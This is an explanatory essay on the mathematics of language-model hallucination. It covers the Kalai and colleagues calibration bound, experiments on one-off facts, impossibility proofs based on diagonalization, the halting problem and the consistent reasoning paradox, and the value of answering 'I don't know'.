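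Any language model can attempt this task, because it gives every text a probability. If there are |*E*| plausible errors, the rule marks a text as valid when its probability is above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise. A model that has learned to spell gives "Greetings" a much higher probability than "Greatings", so it classifies such pairs well, but it cannot distinguish the correct date of birth from a wrong one for a person it has never read about.

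Kalai and colleagues prove that for any language model, whatever its design,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

The terms are as follows:

- err is the share of the model's own output that consists of errors.
- err_iiv is the share of the mixed list that the model marks wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*| / |*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when a question has few right answers and many wrong ones.
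- δ is the gap in distributional calibration, |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, where *T* contains the texts that the model marks as valid.

When the model answers questions, |*V*| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, and |*E*| the smallest number of wrong ones.

The factor of 2 is there because a classifier with no information still gets half of the list right. A 50% error rate on the list therefore corresponds to an error rate of nearly 100% when the model writes.

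The proof considers the two ways the classifier can be wrong. First, the classifier may mark a false statement as valid. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the list, but the classifier marks it as valid only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The model therefore writes the false statements marked as valid at least twice as often as they appear on the list.

Second, the classifier may mark a true statement as an error. Suppose this happens to true statements that make up 30% of the training source, and so 15% of the list. If the model is calibrated, it also gives a total probability of 30% to the texts the classifier marks as errors. True statements can account for only a little of that, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the 30%, again about twice the 15%, must go to false statements. Adding the two cases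 gives the theorem, with δ accounting for any miscalibration.

### Three models and one unknown birthday

For example, suppose a model is asked for a person's birthday, which the source always gives correctly but the model has never seen. The right date and "I don't know" both count as valid, and the other 364 dates are errors, so |*V*| / |*E*| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The table applies the theorem to three possible models.

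| The model's answer | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 100% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always 3 July, which is wrong | 100.3% | 100% | none | 100% |
| Always "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | none | 0% |

The first model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it marks every date as an error, including the right one. It is perfectly calibrated, and the bound almost exactly equals its true error rate.

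The other two models are as badly calibrated as possible, and the theorem places no limit on either. One is always wrong and the other never is. A model has to give up calibration to avoid errors on such questions, but giving it up can leave the errors in place or make them worse.

### The bound for arbitrary facts

To get a figure for a whole class of facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers. The training text contains questions with their correct answers, and may also contain questions answered with "I don't know".

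The main step in the proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, is to imagine that somebody picks the correct answer to a question only after the model has finished training. This is possible when the training text never answers the question, because the text then contains no information about the answer. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, it will misclassify the possible answers half of the time on average. The theorem doubles this rate, which gives an error rate of about 100% on facts the model has not seen. The Good-Turing method estimates the share of fresh examples that concern such facts.

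With at least 99% probability, the result is

err ≥ *s* − 2 / |*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and *s* is the share of them whose question receives an answer exactly once in the training text. |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, 20% of which are one-off facts:

- The starting figure, *s*, is 20%.
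- With 364 wrong dates for each person, 2 / |*E*| is 0.55%.
- The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42 and the square root is 10,000, so the third term is (35 + 110.5) / 10,000, or 1.46%.

That leaves 18.0% minus δ. The 2025 and 2026 versions use the same constants. In the supplement, Kalai and colleagues derive the third term as 6 ln(3*N*/γ) / √*N*, where γ is the permitted chance of failure. When γ is 1%, the constant part of the numerator is 6 ln 300, or 34.2, which they round up to 35.

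The third term matters more for small training sets. With a million examples it is 11.8%, so the bound falls to 7.7%, and with 100,000 there is no bound. The proof guarantees less about models trained on less text, but those models don't necessarily hallucinate less.

The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that would err at most 20.1% of the time in the example. The model memorizes every answer it sees. For a question it has never seen answered, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding abstentions to the training text is therefore not enough to prevent these errors, because a model that copies the frequency of abstentions does not limit them to the questions it cannot answer.

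Kalai and colleagues summarize the example by saying that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, which is easy to misread. The theorem guarantees errors on birthdays missing from the training text, and the facts that appear only once are used only to estimate how many are missing. The percentage also weights each question by how often it comes up. Einstein's birthday comes up often and an obscure person's hardly ever, so the model could lack the birthdays of far more than 20% of people.

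The 20% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any real training set. Kalai and Vempala note that developers remove duplicates from their training text, which might leave more facts that appear only once. They also note that in many collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows. Where that holds, adding text repeats some facts that had appeared only once but also introduces new ones.

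### Why pretraining leads to calibration

The bound has little force unless δ is small. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that pretraining makes it so. Pretraining minimizes the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over texts *x* from the source, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts them. Suppose that texts in *T* make up 60% of the source but the model gives them a total probability of only 50%. It could then predict better by multiplying all their probabilities by a factor *s′* slightly above 1 and reducing the others to compensate. If *L* is the average loss,

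|d*L* / d*s′*| = δ at *s′* = 1

so the size of the calibration gap is exactly the rate at which this adjustment would start to reduce the loss. Training changes the parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss, and as long as the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, it should end up with δ close to zero.

This argument has a gap, because *L* is the loss on fresh text from the source, but developers train on a finite sample. A model that memorized its training examples and repeated them at random would fit the sample very well and never state a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues mention this model but set it aside because it predicts fresh text badly. A model that sees most of its training text only once or a few times is unlikely to memorize it this way, but the argument becomes less secure the more often the model is trained on the same text.

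The evidence from a real model is indirect. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala note that the test measured calibration in choosing between four options, while their theorem requires calibration of whole statements.

The argument does not depend on models writing one word at a time. Any probability distribution over documents also determines the probabilities for each next word, and Kalai and colleagues remark that human speakers produce one word at a time too. The snowballing errors described earlier are a separate problem, caused by the limits of particular models and not by the statistics of prediction.

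### Models that never hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the reading that hallucinations are inevitable, though the title of their 2023 paper suggests it. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions in its database, do arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would imitate its training text very poorly, so δ would be large.

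Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. When all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must also innovate. Das and Srivastava prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates will with high probability also hallucinate, because true statements are rare among the unseen ones and the model has no way to pick them out. A badly calibrated model can therefore reliably avoid hallucination only if it also stops producing statements outside its training data.

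Under Kalai and Vempala's weaker set of assumptions, the bound shrinks as the training set grows and eventually disappears, which left open the possibility that a large enough training set could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava obtain bounds that don't depend on the size of the training set and need no additional assumption. In their framework, more data alone can't eliminate hallucinations if the model continues to innovate.

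### How realistic the assumptions are

The argument is stronger because it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues reasonably expect to raise the error rate.

The assumption that each question has one correct answer, written in one way, restricts the result more. If a question has 100 acceptable answers and 900 wrong ones, |*V*| / |*E*| is 11%, which lowers the bound by 11 percentage points. A yes-or-no question that also accepts "I don't know" has two valid replies and one wrong one, so the ratio is 200% and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't allow for abstention.

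The weakest assumption is probably that facts are independent. A person's graduation date limits the possible years of birth, and a name may suggest a nationality. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some people eat the same lunch every day, and that a model could learn such habits and hallucinate less. They also concede that real documents, which usually contain several related facts, might allow a lower hallucination rate than their theorem gives. The bound works best for details such as the day and month of a person's birth, which are almost unrelated to other facts.

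Das and Srivastava point out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a statement counts as a fact if the source could produce it and as a hallucination if not, whether or not it is true. If the source is Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia does not contain is a hallucination. This matters little for arbitrary facts but would be absurd for arithmetic, where a model can produce a correct sum that nobody has written down. Kalai and Vempala exclude such facts from their theorem for this reason.

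The 2025 theorem also assumes that each question comes up as often in use as it does in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the frequencies differ. That is likely if people ask about unfamiliar subjects, but the error rate could be lower if they mostly ask about famous people. Tests like SimpleQA use questions chosen to be hard for models, so their results can't confirm or refute the predicted percentage.

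The argument about calibration applies to a model that has only gone through pretraining. The inequality holds for an assistant too, but post-training can make δ large, and then the inequality no longer guarantees any errors. In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. The paper attributes their persistence largely to tests that reward guessing, an argument that does not follow from the theorem.

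### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough that they could control everything the models learned. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it did not match a real one.

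Miao and Kearns varied how often records were repeated. As the share of one-off records rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of one-off records. Without that subtraction, the bound would rise about twice as steeply as the observed rate. For the bound to hold when every record is a one-off, miscalibration must be at least about 50 points.

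The result fits the theorem but is not strong evidence for the proposed cause. In a sample of fixed size, more repetition means fewer different records. A bigram model then has fewer chances to join the start of one record to the end of another, so part of the rise could come from the model's weakness.

Miao and Kearns then further trained four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven details each. Fewer one-off biographies again meant fewer hallucinations. To test the role of calibration, they also repeated some examples, which makes a model overconfident about them. In one run with the smallest T5 model, where 28% of the facts were one-offs, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. Miscalibration rose, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

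The model's recall of facts stayed about as accurate as it was before the repetition. With ordinary training, its accuracy would have kept improving slowly while the hallucination rate stayed high. Repetition may also make the model bring up the repeated facts too often, which these measures don't capture.

In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, while doing so early reduced them by 8–10%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because miscalibration lowers the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate but not necessarily the actual rate, as the model that always answers "3 July" shows. But a developer can't use the theorem to predict how a given change will affect the actual rate. Miao and Kearns draw only qualitative conclusions because the numerical relationship varied so much between models and datasets.

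The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. The named reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who knew the theorem better than anyone but also had an interest in seeing it confirmed. The work includes no comparable experiment on the pretraining of a large modern model. Such an experiment would be difficult to run because it would require counting how often each fact appears in trillions of words.

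### What reasoning can change

Besides lacking facts, a model may be badly suited to the task, as DeepSeek-V3 was to counting letters. Let opt(*G*) be the lowest misclassification rate that a type of model can reach with any setting of its parameters. The classification theorem then gives

err ≥ 2 × opt(*G*) − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

so a calibrated model of that type will make errors however well its developers train it. Reasoning can help here because it in effect turns the model into a different type with a lower opt(*G*), as DeepSeek-R1's correct count suggests. This is an interpretation of the theorem and not a strict application of it, since V3 and R1 are both post-trained models whose δ is unknown.

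Invented references also seem to belong largely in this category. Authors, journals and libraries publicize new work, so most publications appear in the training text several times, and the one-off bound gives little reason to expect errors. But models became notorious for making up references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity is the cause, which fits Smith and colleagues' later finding that larger models produce better references. The theorem's ideal model remembers everything it has read, whereas real models fail to recall much of what they have stored. Their error rates can therefore be well above the bound, and reasoning can remove some of the excess by recovering stored facts.

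Some questions can in principle be answered by reasoning from the available information, but the computation is too hard to carry out in practice. Kalai and colleagues use the example of decrypting a message without the key.

Reasoning cannot lower the misclassification rate for a birthday missing from the training text, because the proof holds for any method of turning that text into a model. Without a search engine, reasoning can at most lead the model to notice that it cannot work out the answer. Kalai and Vempala observe that people know they can make up a new inequality such as 17 < 124,398, provided it is correct, but can't do the same with the title of a book. They think language models may be able to learn this distinction too.

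## Whether it has been proved that hallucinations cannot be eliminated

The statistical bound leaves a way out, because a model that gives up calibration may make no errors at all. Several papers claim to close it with proofs that cover every possible language model. The mathematics is mostly sound, but it establishes less than the papers' titles suggest, because "eliminating hallucinations" can mean at least four things:

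- Perfection on every input: the system correctly answers anything that anyone could type, however long or strange.
- A negligible error rate: on the inputs it actually receives, the system makes mistakes so rarely that its users can ignore them.
- Safe abstention: the system never states a falsehood, because it says "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise be wrong.
- An error-free domain: the system makes no mistakes on one kind of question, such as multiplication or the departure times in a timetable.

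A pocket calculator has an error-free domain but comes nowhere near perfection on every input, and nobody considers that a defect.

### An answer key written after the test

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computable function, a procedure that takes any text and always finishes with some output. A second function, *f*, gives the one correct output for each input. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

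Their proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A table with three models and three yes-or-no questions can illustrate the proof.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer, *f* | no | yes | yes |

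The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal. Model A answers "yes" to question 1, so the correct answer is "no". Model B answers "no" to question 2, so the correct answer is "yes". The correct answer to question 3 is likewise the opposite of model C's. Every model is therefore wrong at least once.

The recipe also works for an infinite list of models and inputs, with a separate row for each stage of a model's training. All existing models fit on one such list. If questions can have more than two possible answers, Xu and colleagues can make every model on the list wrong infinitely often. They choose the correct output for the tenth input so that it differs from the outputs of the first ten models, and follow the same pattern for every other input. The tenth model is then wrong on the tenth input and every later one. For any single model, they can also construct an *f* that it gets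 wrong, so they conclude that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating, with or without a chain of thought.

The proof's weakness is that it defines the correct answers only after the models' answers are known. It shows that any given model gets some *f* wrong, but not that anybody would ask about that *f*. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one.

A better way to make the connection is to write a program that contains a complete copy of the model, runs the copy on the question "What does this program print?", and then prints something other than the copy's answer. This is a real question with a definite answer, and any answer the model gives is wrong. But for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, the question would be hundreds of billions of characters long, because it would have to include the program.

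The model could also reply "I don't know", which would state nothing false. Under the definition in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, this reply still counts as a hallucination, because it differs from what the program prints, which is the single correct output. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues write that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They limit their conclusion to "useful" models, which eventually answer some question that was not in their training data, and they argue that any such answer is wrong in some formal world.

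That is true, but we can learn little about our world from it. A model that has never seen 48,317 × 2,906 and answers 140,409,202 is right, even though one can define another function for which the correct output would be different.

Xu and colleagues also exempt models that can use search engines, calculators or other outside help, since these can supply information about *f* that the training examples lack. Strictly, a model combined with a fixed database is also a computable function, so someone could construct a new *f* that the pair gets wrong. In practice, facts such as people's birthdays are not chosen to contradict the database.

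"Hallucination is Inevitable" also lists tasks that take too long to compute, which are closer to practice than its general proof. One task is to write out every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 40 there are over a trillion strings, and no existing model could finish. Another is to decide whether some of the numbers in a long list add up to a given total. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can do this for every list. These are limits on what models can compute, but a model that says a task is too large has not hallucinated.

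Mohsin and colleagues restate the diagonal theorem and conclude that hallucination-free language models are mathematically impossible. On questions that no program can decide, they describe a dilemma in which refusing "reveals incompleteness" and answering leads to hallucination. By their own account, then, a system can avoid hallucinating on these questions by refusing to answer, which leaves it incomplete but does not mislead anyone.

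### The halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) use this halting problem and related results to argue that every stage of building and using a language model, from compiling the training data to generating text, has a nonzero probability of producing hallucinations. They conclude that better designs, better data and fact-checking cannot eliminate them.

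*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) contains a compact proof of the part that concerns the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a language model always says correctly whether a program will stop.
2. Write a second program that passes any program to the model and prints the model's answer.
3. The second program solves the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so the model must sometimes be wrong.

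The model must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected version would make none, which is impossible.

The argument works only if the model always gives an answer. A cautious program, asked whether another program ever stops, can run it for a million steps, say "yes" if it stops, and otherwise say "I don't know". It will leave many questions unanswered but never be wrong. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, regard this kind of inevitability as a trivial consequence of classical theory. They say it applies only to chatbots that always answer, and that Turing had already discussed it in 1950.

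The broader claim by Banerjee and colleagues does not follow from the halting problem. Turing proved that no single method can determine whether every program will halt, but a model doesn't need such a method to name the capital of France. Their examples of hallucination include a model giving a patient's blood sugar as 150 mg/dL instead of 120, and another dating Neil Armstrong's moon landing to 1959. Anybody with the patient's record or an encyclopedia can catch these errors, and undecidability is no reason for them to persist.

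A related argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) concludes directly from such statements that hallucinations are inevitable. But a model can correctly answer that a statement can't be proved or disproved in a given system. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. An acceptable answer to whether it is true is that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it.

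*Loki's Dance of Illusions* also relies on the claim that a language model cannot predict how many words it will generate. Even if this is true, an answer whose length the model cannot predict can still be correct, and developers set a maximum length anyway.

### People and other programs

These proofs assume almost nothing about language models except that they are computable, so they apply equally to a chess program, a tax calculator or any other software that is required to respond correctly to every possible text.

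Whether the theorems apply to people depends on whether a program could in principle reproduce everything a human mind does, which philosophers dispute. But there is no sign that people can do what the theorems rule out. Consider a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. For well over two centuries, no mathematician could work out whether it would ever stop. They avoided hallucinating an answer by saying that they didn't know.

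Because the theorems apply to every computable model, they also can't explain why some models hallucinate much less than others. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 are both computable, so the large gap between their hallucination rates on SimpleQA Verified must have another cause.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

A system that has to answer every input will make infinitely many errors if inputs can be any length. Suzuki and colleagues prove the stronger result that there is a single set of acceptable answers on which every possible language model fails infinitely often. But they also prove that the probability of an error can be made as close to zero as one likes.

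The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose a system receives the number 1 half of the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If it is wrong on every number above 20, it is wrong on infinitely many inputs, but it makes a mistake only about once in a million uses.

The positive result requires that every answer in the training data be acceptable, that the training inputs be drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and that there be enough of them. To know in advance how many are enough, the developer also needs a limit on how often very long inputs occur. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about grammar or meaning, and the correct answers do not have to be computable.

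Their proof uses a deliberately simple algorithm called Rote Memorizer. It stores every training input with its answer and returns an empty text for anything else. With enough training data, it will have seen nearly every input that is likely to come up. A sufficient number of examples is

*m* = (*K* / τ) ln(*K* / 2τ), with *K* = |Σ|ⁿ⁺¹

where |Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet and τ is an upper limit on the share of inputs longer than *n* characters. With 26 letters and a space, and *n* = 50, *K* is already about 10⁷³, and *m* is larger still.

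No developer could collect that much data. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about language. Real models need far less data because language has regularities. The theorem doesn't offer a practical way to build a model, but it does show that errors on infinitely many inputs need not matter. If a real model hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

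The result is also consistent with the bound based on one-off facts, because the share of such facts would be close to zero in a training set that large.

Whether a tiny error rate is good enough depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues draw a comparison with data compression, where engineers accept methods that fail with very small probability. But an error in a medical dose may matter even if it is rare. The guarantee also holds only for inputs drawn from the training distribution, so it does not cover a person who searches for inputs that make the system fail.

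### Avoiding errors and covering everything valid

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan study a different task in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). A generator receives valid texts one at a time, never an invalid one, and has to produce new valid texts. It isn't told which other texts are valid, but it has an endless list of candidate sets, one of which is the set of all valid texts. They prove that a generator can always reach a point after which it makes no more errors, although it may never be able to detect that it has reached that point.

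In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas prove that for many collections of candidate sets, a large class of generators can't both stop making errors and achieve breadth, the ability to produce every valid text.

A small example shows the conflict. Suppose the valid texts are either all positive whole numbers or all but one, and the generator has to find out which. One strategy is to treat the smallest number that has not yet appeared as invalid and all others as valid. If 7 is the invalid number, the strategy works as soon as 1 to 6 have appeared. If every number is valid, the strategy never produces an invalid number, but at every step it rejects one valid number.

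No strategy does better in every case. An opponent who chooses the order of the examples can hold back 1 until the generator rejects it. The generator must eventually do so, because 1 might be invalid. The opponent then shows 1 and holds back the next unseen number until the generator rejects that too, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so all of them were valid, but the generator has repeatedly rejected valid numbers.

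This matters for a model that should write varied text, because the safest way to avoid errors may be to write only a narrow range of text. It matters less for answering questions, because a user who asks for a birthday wants one correct date and does not need a model that could produce every true sentence about birthdays.

Kalavasis and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears if the generator receives examples of invalid texts. In the example, the generator could treat every number as valid until somebody told it that 7 was not. Post-training can supply such feedback, but only for errors that somebody finds.

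### Components that compete

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks inside the model. He pictures the production of an answer as an auction in which the model's components, each with partial knowledge, compete to influence the result. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

- Each component reports its knowledge truthfully.
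- The combined answer carries no more confidence than the components supplied.
- Every relevant component contributes.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that, under certain conditions, these properties can't all hold. In the auction version, the components must share a relevant fact and compete to assert it. In a second version, the components must assign different probabilities to the word that actually comes next. A third version covers the step in which a transformer adds up its internal contributions. The conflict between the properties always appears there under his way of accounting for confidence, but its size depends on how one divides the model into parts.

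The second version relies on Jensen's inequality. Suppose two components assign probabilities of 90% and 50% to the word that comes next, and the model averages them to 70%. The usual penalty for a forecast is −log of the probability it gave to what happened. The two components' penalties are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40, while the combined forecast's penalty is only 0.36. Karpowicz treats a gap of this kind as confidence that no component supplied. But the gap is hardly evidence of error, since the same inequality explains why averaging several forecasts is usually a good idea.

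Karpowicz's own example shows that the conflict has little to do with falsehood. A user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but not about how they ended. It could invent an agreement that cut tariffs by 15%, or it could answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz acknowledges that the second answer is truthful and uses the information the model has. He objects only that users may find it irritating and unsatisfying.

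He also states that his theorem does not prove that the output must be false, since a correct answer can be given with too much confidence. He uses "hallucination" to mean a violation of the ideal process, not a plausible falsehood. Separately, he points out that a program can sometimes certify that an answer stays within what a given body of evidence supports, though the answer may still be false if the evidence is wrong.

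### When the future differs from the past

The guarantee of a negligible error rate holds only if a system's future inputs resemble its training data. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that we can't assume this of real systems, because they operate in an open world, where new tasks keep appearing and old regularities may fail. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but is then slaughtered.

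He separates three sources of error. The first is outdated knowledge, as when a model names Chang'an as the capital of China, which he does not call hallucination. A model may also misremember its training data, an error that developers can in principle correct. Finally, it may generalize wrongly from its data to a new case, and he considers this kind of hallucination inevitable. A second model trained to detect the errors would not solve the problem, because it too would have to generalize.

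The argument is persuasive against any permanent guarantee of accuracy, because a finite record of the past can't establish how often a system will be wrong about a future that may differ from it. But its premise shows only that nobody can rule out errors in advance, not that errors must occur.

It is also much less convincing against abstention. Bowen Xu grants that a model can avoid many supposedly inevitable wrong answers by saying "I don't know", but he objects that nobody wants a machine that only repeats what it has stored. If someone tells a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x*, it should be able to work out 1 × 2. It should, but it can deduce the answer from those two statements without any risky generalization. A system can give the answers it can derive and say "I don't know" when it would have to extrapolate.

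A system that stated only what its evidence strictly implies would be less useful, because much of what people want from an expert, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, goes beyond that. It could report that something has always happened so far, but couldn't predict that it would happen again. A system can instead express such judgments as probabilities, which may turn out to be poor estimates but aren't falsehoods stated as fact.

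Bowen Xu also criticizes the diagonal proof. He notes that real models have a maximum input length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. This is correct, but such a training set could not be built in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

### The same question in different words

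Bastounis and colleagues have a more surprising result, which they call the consistent reasoning paradox. They define consistent reasoning as giving the right answer to a problem however it is worded. For example, a person who knows that Lisa is 179 cm tall and John is 178 cm will say that Lisa is taller, whichever of them the question mentions first.

In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments as quickly as possible. The treatments deliver *a*₁ and *a*₂ per second. If *a*₁ is 1/10 and *a*₂ is 1/2, she should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. In general, using only the faster treatment is best, and if the two are equally fast, any way of dividing the dose takes the same time.

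If the rates are written as fractions, a simple program can always compare them correctly. But a rate can also be described by a computer program that produces its digits one at a time. If two such programs have both produced 0.5000 so far, the rates may be equal, or they may differ at the next digit or the millionth.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system that accepts problems in every equivalent wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited memory and time. Yet an error-free program exists for the same problems if each comes in one fixed wording. The result is stronger than the halting argument because it concerns problems that programs can solve. Bastounis and colleagues also show that these problems are strictly easier than the halting problem, and their proof doesn't rely on it.

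They can also write down questions on which a given system will fail. If the programming language is MATLAB, such a question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the system's own code. For a large language model, that would be enormously long. Bastounis and colleagues reply that only the code for basic arithmetic is needed, which is usually a small part of the whole. But it is hard to extract the part of a neural network that does arithmetic.

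They also claim that an AI with human-like intelligence can't be "almost sure" of its answers, since no checker, even one that uses randomness, can do better than a coin flip on every input. The theorem only rules out success on every input, so it is compatible with a checker that is right on 95% of the questions people actually ask.

The proposed solution is a system with a time limit. To compare the two treatments, it could compute more digits of each rate until the rates clearly differ, then give the answer with a proof. If time runs out first, it outputs "I don't know". It is never wrong, and with enough time it solves every case except those in which the rates are equal, where it never reaches a conclusion.

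Bastounis and colleagues prove that the time limit is unavoidable. A system can recognize an answer once it has found one, but no program can always tell in advance that it will never find one. People also give up on problems after a while without having proved that they could not have solved them. On this view, human-like reasoning does bring human-like fallibility, but a system can be fallible by failing to answer, without ever answering wrongly.

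### A database, a calculator and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues' counterexample is a program that answers using a question database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know", so it also avoids hallucinating by abstaining. It does not contradict the diagonal theorem, under which every "I don't know" in place of a correct output counts as an error. The two sides define "hallucination" differently, and on the ordinary meaning Kalai and colleagues are right that hallucinations can be avoided.

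Even if such a program is barely useful, it refutes the claim that every system must hallucinate, because one counterexample is enough. The program is also less limited than it looks, since its calculator correctly answers an unlimited number of questions that nobody has stored. Developers could add other reliable procedures, such as a unit converter, a timetable and the rules of chess. Bastounis and colleagues suggest building up a chatbot in this way, with a procedure for each subject that can detect when to give up.

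A more serious difficulty is that the program has to interpret the question. It is safe but tiresome to use if it answers only questions worded exactly as in its database. If it accepts other wordings, it may misjudge whether two questions mean the same thing. "What is the meaning of lead?", an example from Banerjee and colleagues, could be about a metal or about leadership. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* similarly argues that no program can classify every user's intention correctly. The program can avoid a false statement by displaying the stored question with its answer, so that the user sees which question it has answered.

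Entries also go out of date. A database that correctly names a country's president today may be wrong next year, so the program would have to state the date each answer applies to. The counterexample holds with these precautions, but each one makes the answers narrower or less convenient. The theorems don't show how much a general assistant would have to leave unanswered to be nearly as safe.

### What each result rules out

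| Result | Main assumptions | Meaning of "eliminate" that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | The model is computable, each input has one correct output, and "I don't know" counts as an error | Perfection on every input |
| Halting problem (Banerjee and colleagues; *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*) | The system always answers, and users can ask about any program | Perfection on every input, and an error-free domain that includes all questions about whether programs stop |
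| Breadth trade-off (Kleinberg and Mullainathan; Kalavasis and colleagues) | The generator sees only valid examples and must be able to produce every valid text | None of the four; it rules out combining freedom from error with full breadth |
| Competing components (Karpowicz) | Components compete over a shared fact or disagree about the outcome, and a fixed rule accounts for their confidence | None of the four, because the answer may be true |
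| Open world (Bowen Xu) | The future may differ from the past without limit, and the system must extrapolate | A permanent guarantee of a negligible error rate |
| Consistent reasoning paradox (Bastounis and colleagues) | The system always answers and accepts every equivalent description of a problem | Perfection on every input, and an error-free domain even for some basic arithmetic |
| Negligible probability (Suzuki and colleagues) | All training answers are acceptable, and training inputs come from the distribution in use, possibly in astronomical numbers | None; it shows that a negligible error rate is possible in principle |
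| Database and calculator (Kalai and colleagues) | The entries are true and current, and the program identifies the question correctly | None; it shows that safe abstention is possible |

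## How far saying "I don't know" can reduce hallucinations

A program that answers only from a database and a calculator never hallucinates, but it leaves most questions unanswered. The same is true of a model that declines every question, which makes it useless. In practice, the number of correct answers a model gives up for each wrong one it avoids depends on how well it can distinguish them in advance.

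### When an answer is worth the risk

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *L* points, answering raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above *L* / (1 + *L*). The table gives this threshold for four penalties, with the average score from answering at two levels of confidence.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
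|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

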